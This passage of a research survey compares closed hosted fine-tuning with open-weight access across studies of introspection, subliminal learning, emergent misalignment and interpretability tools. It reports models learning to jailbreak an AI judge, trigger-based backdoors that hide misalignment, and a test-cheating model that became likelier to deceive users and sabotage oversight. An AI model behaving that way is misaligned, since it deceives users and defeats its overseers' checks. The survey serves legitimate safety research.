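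Reinforcement learning with a judge that the jailbreak actually fooled then soon made the jailbreak the model's usual response. The model never tried it when the prompt said that a human would judge the review. OpenAI did not offer hosted reinforcement fine-tuning until 2025.

### Questions about the model's own behavior

Researchers have also studied what a model can report about itself. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model has information about its own behavior that it could not have got from its training data. The researchers gave the model a prompt and asked it to predict a property of the response it would give, such as the second character or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. They then ran the prompt separately to check the prediction.

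Binder, Chua and colleagues tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, then tested how well it predicted that behavior on six datasets kept out of training. Untuned models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Tuning raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model that accurately predicts its own behavior might be using inside information, or it might have learned from the training examples how models like it tend to answer. To test this, the researchers trained a second model to predict the first, using the same number and mix of examples. If the second model is at least as capable but predicts less accurately, the first seems to be using information beyond the examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did.

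In a further test, researchers tuned a model to behave differently in some situations, without telling it how its behavior had changed elsewhere. It still predicted its own behavior accurately. But models did badly at predicting longer outputs, such as a story they would write.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects to such comparisons because the two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn most easily, and either difference could give one model an advantage unrelated to introspection. The models in *Looking Inward* also differed in how they were tuned. Binder, Chua and colleagues tuned Llama with LoRA and GPT-4o by OpenAI's undisclosed method. They ruled out a shortage of training examples as the reason for GPT-4o's lower score, but they could not match the two methods. Two versions of one open-weight model, tuned in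 the same way, would allow a cleaner comparison.

The researchers also trained Llama through an API, paying Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, to run the training. This gave them the convenience of hosted tuning without a closed model, so it is hard to credit that convenience to OpenAI's decision to open its own models to fine-tuning.

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao, Evans and colleagues asked models about behavior they had learned in tuning. A model tuned to write insecure code can state that its code is insecure, even though it was tuned only to write the code, not to describe it. The design is close to the function task, with the model's own behavior in place of the function x − 1. A suitable control is the same model tuned on secure code, since tuning of any kind might make a model more likely to report faults.

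The experiment requires only supervised fine-tuning, so researchers can also run it on an open-weight model. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) investigated the mechanism, which requires access to a model's internals.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, one model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2025. The researcher tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, has it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982, and then tunes a student model on the numbers. The numbers contain no mention of cats, but the student sometimes picks up the obsession and talks enthusiastically about cats when asked about its favorite animal.

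Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. They also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. Schrodi and colleagues found it in the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's open-weight Gemma 3.

The effect is supposed to depend on the teacher and student sharing a base model. The proposed explanation is that the numbers carry faint statistical traces of the teacher's state, and that only a student with the same starting weights will respond to them in the same way. A proper test would compare a student that starts from exactly the same weights as the teacher with one that has the same design and training data but a different random starting point.

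Researchers outside OpenAI cannot tell whether GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share a base model, because they have only the product names and OpenAI does not publish enough about how it made the two models. With open weights, a researcher can check that two weight files are identical, or train small models that differ only in their random seed.

If a trait passes from one model to the other, a researcher who doesn't know whether they share a base model could conclude either that they do or that a shared base is unnecessary. If the trait doesn't pass, the models may have different bases, or a shared base may not be enough. She can interpret either result only by assuming the theory that transmission depends on a shared base, but then she is using the experiment to guess at the models' ancestry rather than to test the theory.

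The tuning method raises the same difficulty. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. The researchers used open-weight models because they could not find out how OpenAI tunes its own. If they are right, the results on GPT-4o suggest that OpenAI uses LoRA or something that behaves like it. But if OpenAI trains all the weights, the explanation is incomplete. Outsiders cannot tell which is true by reproducing the effect on GPT-4o.

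### Whether the closed models were needed

The table sets out which models the researchers tuned in each study, how they reached them and what happened on open-weight models.

| Study | Models tuned | Route | Result on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented chatbots (Evans, 2023) | GPT-3, Llama | OpenAI's service; Llama's weights | Worked; nearly as good as prompting with one fact, much weaker with two |
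| Hints about jailbreaks (Evans, 2023) | Llama | Llama's weights | 4% of reviews before reinforcement learning |
| Reversal Curse (Berglund and colleagues) | GPT-3, Llama-1 | OpenAI's service; Llama's weights | Same failure, close to 0% in the reverse order |
| *Connecting the Dots*, logic task | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 | OpenAI's service; Llama's weights | Above baseline at 8 and 70 billion weights |
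| *Connecting the Dots*, other four tasks | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 on three of them | OpenAI's service | No test |
| *Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | OpenAI's service; Fireworks for Llama | Llama predicted itself 17 points better than GPT-4o did |
| Subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues; Schrodi and colleagues) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 | OpenAI's service; open weights | Present in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B |

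Whenever the researchers in these studies tried an open-weight model, they found the effect. None of the studies reports an effect that appeared in a closed model but not in an open one from the same months, the result that would best support the claim that access to closed models made the work possible. This pattern could partly reflect selection, because a failed attempt on a small open model is easy to leave out of a paper.

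Four of the five tasks in *Connecting the Dots* are the best remaining candidates for experiments that needed hosted fine-tuning. Evans said in the interview that GPT-3.5 already struggled with some tasks and that a weaker model might fail altogether. He also said that Llama 3 was not out when they did the work. Llama 2 was, but the paper reports no test of it. His concern about weaker models was reasonable, and if he was right, those four tasks required hosted fine-tuning for some months.

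The one task they repeated on Llama 3 gives some reason to doubt this. The model sees the results of logical formulas and has to infer whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1. The version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which fits on a single A100 GPU, did better than the one with 70 billion when asked directly for a variable's value.

The comparison with GPT-3.5 is unequal because Treutlein and colleagues trained the Llama models on 384,000 examples and the GPT models on 32,000. Llama 3 may have needed twelve times as much data, but the extra data came from a short program that can generate any number of examples.

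Access to hosted fine-tuning mattered least for the discovery of the Reversal Curse. Berglund and colleagues note that Allen-Zhu and Li published the same finding a few days after them, using models they had trained from scratch. At about the same time, Grosse and colleagues found evidence of it by estimating which training documents influence a model's answers. The field would have known about the Reversal Curse by the end of 2023 even without OpenAI's service.

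Closed models added to what these papers could show. A failure to reverse facts is more striking in a model with 175 billion weights than in one with 7 billion, where the small size might explain it. *Looking Inward* needed a second model at least as capable as Llama 70B and used GPT-4o. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggested that the ability grows with scale, though the researchers could not be sure that OpenAI had built and tuned the two models in the same way.

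With hosted fine-tuning, a small team could afford to repeat an experiment often enough to see how much the results varied. The main results of *Connecting the Dots* used at least 74 fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 and 28 of GPT-4 across five tasks. Assuming 80 tokens per document, one run of the function task used 7.7 million tokens, which would have cost about $61 at OpenAI's 2023 price. Ten runs with new names and new data would have cost about $610.

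OpenAI's prices and rules also affected which models the paper used. The researchers did not run the function task on GPT-4 because fine-tuning it cost too much. For another task, they switched to a different version of GPT-3.5 to get around OpenAI's limits on fine-tuning each version.

Some of the group's experiments required access that was not open to every customer. The group thanks OpenAI for access to GPT-4 tuning and for credits under its Researcher Access Program. In a later forum comment, Evans wrote that the program had also given his group tuning with the moderation checks switched off, for another paper. He thought that some of that paper's experiments would have passed the checks anyway, and noted that the group had repeated others on open models.

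### Questions first, or tools first

A rival explanation for this line of work is that Evans and his collaborators already had the questions and used whichever capable models they could train. Evans's own account in the interview supports this. He said he looks for areas that need conceptual or philosophical work, where people discuss an idea such as self-awareness in AI but lack both a full definition and a way to measure it, and he then tries to supply them.

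He had studied analytic philosophy and the philosophy of science, and had run experiments on human cognition. He said he did much of his thinking alone, with pen and paper or at a whiteboard. Given these interests, he would probably have studied models' behavior even if he had had full access to their weights.

The group was already training GPT-3 and Llama to draw unstated conclusions in the summer of 2023, before GPT-3.5 Turbo opened for fine-tuning on August 22, so access to a better model cannot explain why the work began. That access may explain its later growth, since *Connecting the Dots* relied mostly on GPT-3.5.

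There is weaker support for the rival explanation's claim that these questions needed capable models. At the end of 2023, Evans reported that larger models were not much better at out-of-context reasoning after he accounted for their better general reasoning. The later comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 suggested otherwise, but it covered only two models. Subliminal learning also occurred in a model with only 4 billion parameters. For some of these questions, using a capable model was more a reasonable precaution than a requirement.

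When asked in the interview how he comes up with ideas, Evans mentioned pen and paper, conversations, years of experimenting with prompts, and being able to fine-tune state-of-the-art models through OpenAI's API, which he called "quite cheap and convenient" and good for trying many things. If quick trials on the API helped him find ideas, the service affected which questions he asked as well as how fast he answered them.

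But he gave this as one source among several, and nobody asked him what he would have done without it. In the same interview he praised the open models available by then and said people overrated how much safety research needs industrial-scale computing. He seems to have regarded the API as the best of several adequate tools.

Three papers from 2026 address similar questions. According to the titles on Evans's forum page, *Negation Neglect* is about models that fail to learn negations in training, *Consciousness Cluster* is about the preferences of models that claim to be conscious, and *Value Leakage* is about how a model's own values silently shape its answers. *Negation Neglect* closely resembles the Reversal Curse, in which training also fails to teach a simple logical step. The titles are evidence that interest in these questions lasted, but not that it depended on any particular service.

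The same page lists *Activation Oracles*, a paper on training language models to explain activations. That work needs access to a model's internals, which OpenAI's service did not provide, so Evans did not limit himself to research the service could support.

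## One finding studied with three kinds of access

In February 2025 a group that included Evans reported that GPT-4o began to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice after they used OpenAI's service to fine-tune it only on computer code with security holes. Broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow flawed task is called emergent misalignment. Within months other researchers reproduced the effect on open-weight models, and OpenAI studied it with full access to its own models. The phenomenon was roughly the same in each case, so it is possible to compare what researchers could learn with each kind of access.

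### Insecure code and its controls

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found the effect by accident, as Li, Dai and colleagues note in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Betley and Tan's group had already tuned models to write insecure code for *Tell me about yourself*.

The training file contains 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that has a security flaw the user did not ask for and the assistant does not mention. The researchers trained GPT-4o on the file once, then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of the answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the researchers reworded the prompts to resemble coding tasks.

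Betley and colleagues built two control datasets. In one, the assistant answers the same requests with secure code. In the other, it writes the same insecure code, but the user has requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. Since the second control contains the same code as the original dataset, the code alone cannot be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model responds to the bad intention implied by giving someone insecure code they didn't ask for.

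*Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026, with a *Peer Review File* containing the referees' reports and the authors' replies. One referee preferred the simpler explanation that words like "for my class" give the model a harmless context to respond to. The controls cannot distinguish between the two explanations because both predict the same answers.

Other tests narrowed down the cause. When the researchers put examples of insecure code in the prompt instead of training on them, the effect did not appear, so someone with only black-box access could not have found it this way. The researchers also trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. These models were broadly misaligned when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who did not know about the trigger would have missed the problem. Training on a second dataset,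 of number sequences with bad associations such as 666, had a similar effect, but training on sequences that GPT-4o wrote without a malicious instruction did not.

The effect was much weaker in other models. A referee pointed out that on 48 further questions the group had written in advance, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. The rate was lower in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini than in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI opened to tuning two months after the preprint, was affected much more strongly.

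### Misaligned or only unfiltered

The group published its data, so anyone with an OpenAI account could try to repeat the experiment. The forum post *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes one attempt, in which GPT-4o was tuned on the same file for one epoch, with a batch size of 4 and a learning-rate multiplier of 2. The original experiment had used these settings as OpenAI's defaults, but the defaults had since changed, so the replicators entered them by hand.

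The replicators' model behaved oddly, but often not badly. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it said it would make kindness mandatory and set up empathy centers. When a user said she was Muslim and asked about God, it answered as though it were Muslim too. It often gave no answer to a question about a user's sex life. They suspected that the tuning had damaged the training that turns a text predictor into a polite assistant, and that the model was reverting to writing like people on the internet.

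They tested this with prompts about religion and drunkenness, and used an unmodified GPT-4o to judge whether a human or a language model had written each answer. It judged the tuned model's answers much more likely to be human-written.

The test lacked a control. One of the original researchers replied that the models tuned on secure code had also become less coherent, but not misaligned, and that the replicators should compare against those. The replicators agreed that the comparison was worth making. They also acknowledged that their theory did not explain the number sequences or the higher rates of misalignment when the model answered in code.

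Another comparison is evidence against the simplest version of their theory. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests, a known way to remove its safeguards, and it behaved very differently from the insecure-code model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse a direct request for something harmful.

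Customers could go no further in settling this dispute on GPT-4o. The natural experiment is to start from a GPT-4o that never had safety training and see whether insecure code still makes it misaligned, but OpenAI's public service tunes only the finished model. Betley and colleagues tested an open-weight base model, which had no chat training, and saw misaligned answers. However, they had to question it through code templates, which a referee thought were too similar to the training data for the result to count.

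### Smaller models and a direction in the activations

Training on insecure code had only a weak effect in the models whose internals researchers could examine, which made the mechanism harder to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues tried to get a stronger effect by replacing the code with three sets of harmful advice, on medicine, risky investments and extreme sports. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw so that they can study it.

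According to the authors' replies in the *Nature* file, Turner and colleagues found the effect in every chat model they tried from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with sizes from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The effect grew with model size except in Gemma. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI's own study (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), notes that a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent 99% of the time.

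Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B on subtly harmful advice in three fields. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) extends the test to Llama-3.3-70B. The studies used different judges and cutoffs, so small differences between the rates below mean little.

| Model | Access | Training data | Misaligned answers |
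|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Hosted | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Hosted | Insecure code | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 | Hosted | Medical, legal, security advice | 48%, 40%, 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open weights | Medical, legal, security advice | 18%, 5%, 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Open weights | Harmful advice (Turner and colleagues) | Up to 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Open weights | Risky financial advice | 40.7% |

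On Chua and colleagues' data, the closed model was affected far more than the open one. But with better training data, Turner and colleagues got twice GPT-4o's original rate from a model that fits on one large GPU. The strong closed model was therefore necessary for a large effect only when the training data was insecure code.

Turner and colleagues also looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. They found that a LoRA adapter of rank 1 on a single weight matrix was enough. At rank 1, the adapter's matrix B is a single column b and its matrix A is a single row a. For an input x, the adapter adds

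(a · x) b

to the layer's output. It can only push the output along one fixed direction, b, by an amount that depends on the input. In a matrix with 5,120 rows and columns, the adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers, about 0.04% of the 26.2 million it leaves alone. OpenAI's service does not allow this experiment.

If such a small change is enough, the misalignment might depend on a single direction in the model's activations. Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for one by averaging a tuned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned answers. They then tested whether this direction causes misalignment, which comparing outputs cannot do. As Wang and colleagues describe it, adding the direction to an ordinary model's activations made the model misaligned. Removing it from several misaligned models, including ones tuned on other data, made them more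 aligned.

Soligo and colleagues concluded that different harmful datasets lead to much the same direction. Most of the cosine similarities they measured were above 0.8, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Li and colleagues found that the similarity depends on which datasets are compared. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had an average of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model tuned on medical advice made it more misaligned.

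This weakens the claim of a universal direction but doesn't undermine the original measurements. Turner and colleagues' three datasets all consist of people asking for advice, and this shared format may explain much of the similarity. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content, the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%.

They also tried to predict the effect before tuning. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured how far the untuned model's activations were from the average for the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the model's answer to it tended to be after tuning. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the untuned models' answers. The −0.73 is for each model's best layer, and the researchers averaged scores over groups of prompts, which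 usually strengthens a correlation. Still, the pattern held across many layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations recorded before tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

Researchers have had less success removing the misalignment by changing activations. In the Llama-3.3-70B experiment, pushing the model's activations toward honesty reduced the rate from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. None of this work could show whether GPT-4o had become misaligned for the same reason as the open models.

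### What OpenAI could do with its own models

Wang and colleagues had access to GPT-4o's weights, part of its training data, and unreleased versions of the model. They first repeated the insecure-code experiment and extended it to wrong advice in eight fields, from car maintenance to mathematics. Training on each set of wrong answers produced misalignment, while training on the matching correct answers did not. An outsider could have run these experiments through the tuning service.

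They then addressed the dispute over "unfiltered" models by experimenting on OpenAI's "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before tuning, 7% of its answers were misaligned, mostly in a few narrow areas. After tuning on wrong advice, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary model. Loss of safety training therefore cannot explain the result, since this model had no safety training. The replicators' broader idea remains partly plausible, because the helpful-only model had still been through chat training that tuning might damage.

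Wang and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning. In the earlier experiments, the model learned from example answers, usually written by another model instructed to be harmful or wrong, so it might have been copying that model's attitude as well as the content. In reinforcement learning, the model gets only a score for its own answers. The researchers rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four areas, and it too became misaligned. The effect was stronger in a helpful-only version. The tuned model sometimes described itself in its written reasoning as having a "bad boy persona."

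To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It had learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on some of that model's original training data. The researchers compared each feature's average activity before and after tuning, picked 1,000 that had increased, and added each one to the untuned model's activations. From these, they identified the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly.

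The top feature, which Wang and colleagues called "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the tuned models behave better. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many kinds of character from its original training text, and that tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, who also behave badly in other ways.

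Li and colleagues dispute this explanation. When they instructed open-weight models to be evil, the answers were harmful regardless of how close the prompt was to the training data. Fine-tuned models, however, gave less harmful answers as prompts became less similar to the training data. This is good evidence against a complete switch to an evil persona, but weaker evidence against Wang and colleagues' account, in which tuning strengthens several features to different degrees and need not affect every prompt equally.

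The toxic persona feature was most useful when behavioral tests found no misalignment. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad data. Mild misalignment appeared once 75% of the code was insecure, or 25% of the health advice was wrong. The feature was already more active at 5% bad data. It was also more active in a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test but had become more likely to deceive users and sabotage oversight.

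Wang and colleagues caution that they knew what kind of misbehavior they were looking for, which made the task easier than a real audit. Outsiders could repeat the tuning of GPT-4o but could not look for the toxic persona feature in it, so they have to rely on OpenAI's report of it or search for something similar in another model.

### Whether the repair lasts

OpenAI's most reassuring result was that the misalignment seemed easy to undo. Wang and colleagues further tuned the insecure-code version of GPT-4o on secure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous case. Tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned.

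Researchers have since tested this kind of repair with both other kinds of access. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first the repair looked even better than OpenAI's. Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and further training on risky advice did not bring it back. Then the team noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the repaired model could become misaligned again.

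Their experiment shows that a repair can seem durable because of something as superficial as answer length, but not that length explains OpenAI's result, which came from another model and other data. The team also found no consistent link between misalignment and the sudden changes in the adapter that Turner and colleagues had reported. Checking for that link requires the adapter's weights at each stage of training.

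Dubiński and colleagues mostly used OpenAI's tuning service. They tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary helpful conversation. The tuned model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they instructed it to write its answers as Python strings, a format that resembles the insecure code training, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, nearly all of them to two of the eight questions. That rate is low, but the untuned model gave no such answers.

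Models trained on a mix of good and bad data can seem aligned on standard questions but give misaligned answers when the prompt resembles the bad data. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation looked fine on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked for a Python string. For GPT-4.1 the figure was 31.2%. In another experiment, the training data consisted of recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

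Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning that the model behaves well until something in the prompt resembles the harmful training data. The misbehavior can extend beyond the original task, so a coding cue in the prompt may lead the model to give harmful advice about an unrelated subject.

They also found a limit to one of the original controls. GPT-4.1 tuned on insecure code "for educational purposes" behaved well on the standard questions, as GPT-4o had in 2025. But when the researchers presented the questions as material for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers. With the same change of wording, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, so the 2025 conclusion was roughly right for the model the group had tested.

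Another supposed remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem expected, in the hope that the model won't repeat it without the instruction. The team tried this with data that had led GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name. The remedy worked in most runs, but adding the training instruction back at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%. Other instructions that shared only a few words with it sometimes triggered the behavior too.

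The team could run many such variations through the hosted service, and they trained ten models for the Hitler experiment alone. But they could only hypothesize that fine-tuning teaches a general tendency and a separate one tied to cues. They cite work by Soligo and colleagues on internal representations as evidence that the two are distinct inside a model.

They also repeated some experiments on the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B and saw the effect there too. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program let them fine-tune the closed models without safety filters. The original insecure-code file had not needed this exemption, because OpenAI's screening did not flag it as malicious.

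### What the referees wanted

In the published reports, no referee for *Nature* objected to the use of closed models. One listed among the key findings that the effect appeared in both open and closed models. The referees' comments on reproducibility were about the code and data, which they called complete and well documented. One referee had not tried to run the code in the first round, but another wrote in the second round that it "is available and runs."

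However, OpenAI's price list no longer includes training for GPT-4o, so working code is not enough to repeat the main experiment. Researchers can still run the published code on open-weight models, where training on insecure code has a weaker effect.

The referee who doubted the educational control also asked what happened to the model's internal activations, and whether its original training data could explain the effect. Betley and colleagues answered the question about activations by citing Soligo, Wang and others. They left the question about training data for future work because it would need substantial projects of its own. In the second round, the referee still complained that the paper had no mechanistic analysis and still had serious reservations about accepting it.

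*Nature* published the paper anyway. The editor had told the authors they could cite the follow-up experiments in other fields without repeating them. A group with only hosted access to its main model could thus publish a finding about behavior in a leading journal and rely on others for the mechanism, because they had already done that research by the time of the review.

### Why so many follow-ups appeared

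Betley and colleagues told the referees that their paper had been cited 72 times in just over seven months. Cheap fine-tuning, the surprising result and the ease of reproducing it on open weights could each have contributed to the count.

Price probably explains the least about why this finding attracted so much attention. Assuming 400 tokens per example, one run on the insecure-code file would have cost $60 at OpenAI's list price for GPT-4o, and three runs on each of the main datasets would have cost $540. People without a grant could afford to replicate the work. But the same service was available for other experiments that attracted less attention, and researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who did not need to rent a model, also published follow-ups.

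Surprise better explains why people with such different access took up the subject at once. One referee found the jump from insecure code to misanthropy "very surprising" and expected it to inspire more work. The skeptical referee thought the result followed from earlier findings that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. The authors replied that refusing harmful requests differs from giving harmful answers to harmless ones, and their comparison with models that had lost their safeguards supports this distinction. Whoever is right, such disagreement among experts is likely to attract further experiments.

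Open weights did the most to determine what those experiments were. Once Turner and colleagues had a reliable effect in small models, others could use it as a standard test case. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes emergent misalignment alongside flattery and cheating on tests in a set of flawed models, with five versions of each trained at sizes from 7 to 20 billion weights and one at 70 billion. Li and colleagues put their tuned models online, so other groups can use them without training their own. Most of the 2026 studies described here read or changed activations, which was impossible through OpenAI's service.

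Hosted tuning mattered most at the beginning. After fine-tuning on insecure code, misaligned answers were conspicuous in GPT-4o but rare in the open models of the time. A group that saw a few strange answers from a smaller model might well have dismissed them as incoherence. Researchers could have found the effect without OpenAI by training Qwen2.5, available since 2024, on bad medical advice, but nobody had a reason to try that before Betley and colleagues published. Access to GPT-4o made the accidental result too large to ignore, which probably brought the discovery forward, perhaps by a good deal.

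The discovery gave researchers studying model internals a new problem to work on, and there is little sign that it drew them away from that work. Andy Arditi, who led the refusal research that the skeptical referee had cited, later looked for misaligned persona features in open-weight models.

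## Why work on model internals settled on open-weight models

A model tuned through OpenAI's service returns only text and the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but researchers who study internals need its activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, each of the 32 layers outputs 4,096 activations for every token. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a common pattern in this research, in which researchers insert their own code between two steps of the model's computation. The code may save activations, overwrite them, collect gradients or train a second network on the saved data. OpenAI's service does not run customers' code inside the model.

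### Reading, adding and replacing activations

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, give an example of reading activations that resembles the flattery experiment. An auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. She could collect conversations in which the user mentions being conservative or liberal, save the activations x at the end of each user's message, and train a probe that computes

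p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b)),

where p is the probability that the user is conservative, and training sets the numbers w and b. If no probe does better than chance on new conversations, the model has probably not registered the user's politics and so can't pander to them. Casper and colleagues consider this stronger evidence than a pile of unbiased answers, because the next prompt might always bring out the bias. A successful probe proves less, since the model may register the user's politics without acting on them.

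To find out whether activations cause a behavior, a researcher has to change them. In August 2023, Alexander Turner and colleagues published a simple way to do this. MATS, a fellowship program for alignment researchers, lists the work among its fellows' projects. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate" separately, then subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations to get a steering vector. If a layer had only two activations, and they were (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate", the steering vector would be (2, −1). Adding it to a new prompt's activations of (0, 4) would give (2, 3), which the later layers would then use. In real models, this method made negative text more positive, and it required no training and only one pair of words.

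Activation patching, which replaces a model's activations on one prompt with those from another, can locate where the model uses a particular piece of information. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris and "The capital of Italy is" with Rome. A researcher saves the activations from the Italian prompt, then runs the French prompt and, at one layer, replaces the activations for "France" with those for "Italy". She measures D, the model's score for Rome minus its score for Paris. If D is −4 for the French prompt, +4 for the Italian prompt and +2 after the replacement, the replacement has raised D by 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 75%. She repeats this for every layer to see where the country matters.

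A cruder version sets activations to a fixed value. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' sample code sets three neurons in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B to 10, which makes the model complete "The truth is the" with "lie".

A probe requires permission to read activations, while steering and patching also require permission to write them.

### From small models to shared tools

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space. For example, two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but a model can store three concepts in directions 120 degrees apart and still distinguish them, as long as two are rarely active at once.

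Sparse autoencoders, the tool OpenAI used on GPT-4o's personas, try to recover these directions. As *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) sets out, the autoencoder turns activations x into a much longer list of features,

c = ReLU(Mx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds x from c. Training rewards an accurate rebuild with few active features. In September 2023 Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper is also on the MATS list, showed that features found this way in small open models were easier to interpret than directions from other methods.

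A researcher can train one autoencoder cheaply, but training them for every layer of a good model costs far more. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Gemma Scope* that this cost limited research outside industry. Their team at Google DeepMind trained and freely released autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion weights, and for some layers of the 27-billion version. In December 2025 the company released autoencoders for every size of Gemma 3. Google DeepMind (2025) believed this to be the largest release of its kind by an AI laboratory, and making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

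Free tools influence which models outsiders study. A student who wants to examine the internals of a chat model can start on Gemma the same day, because free autoencoders for it already exist. With another model of similar quality, she might first have to spend months training them.

Anthropic contributed through its fellowship program, which pays outside researchers to work with the company's mentors. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) credits two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with a library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models. An attribution graph traces a single answer back through the model. The library uses transcoders, networks that imitate part of a layer using a small number of active features. For a given prompt, it computes how much each active feature and input token directly contributes to later features and to the answer, then drops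 the weaker contributions. The graph also includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce, so it gives only a partial account. Researchers can test the graph by changing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

The first demonstrations used Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, the library's tutorial runs on a free online GPU, and the supported models now include Qwen3 up to 14 billion weights, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss with 20 billion and Gemma 3 up to 27 billion. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, lists autoencoders for other models, including those from the company Goodfire for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and those from Alibaba for its Qwen models.

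| Tools | Open-weight models covered | Largest model (billions of weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | 27 (some layers) |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, all sizes | 27 |
| Attribution-graph library | Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3, gpt-oss | 27 |
| Goodfire's autoencoder | Llama 3.3 | 70 |
| NDIF, a remote service | Several, including Llama 3.1 | 405 |

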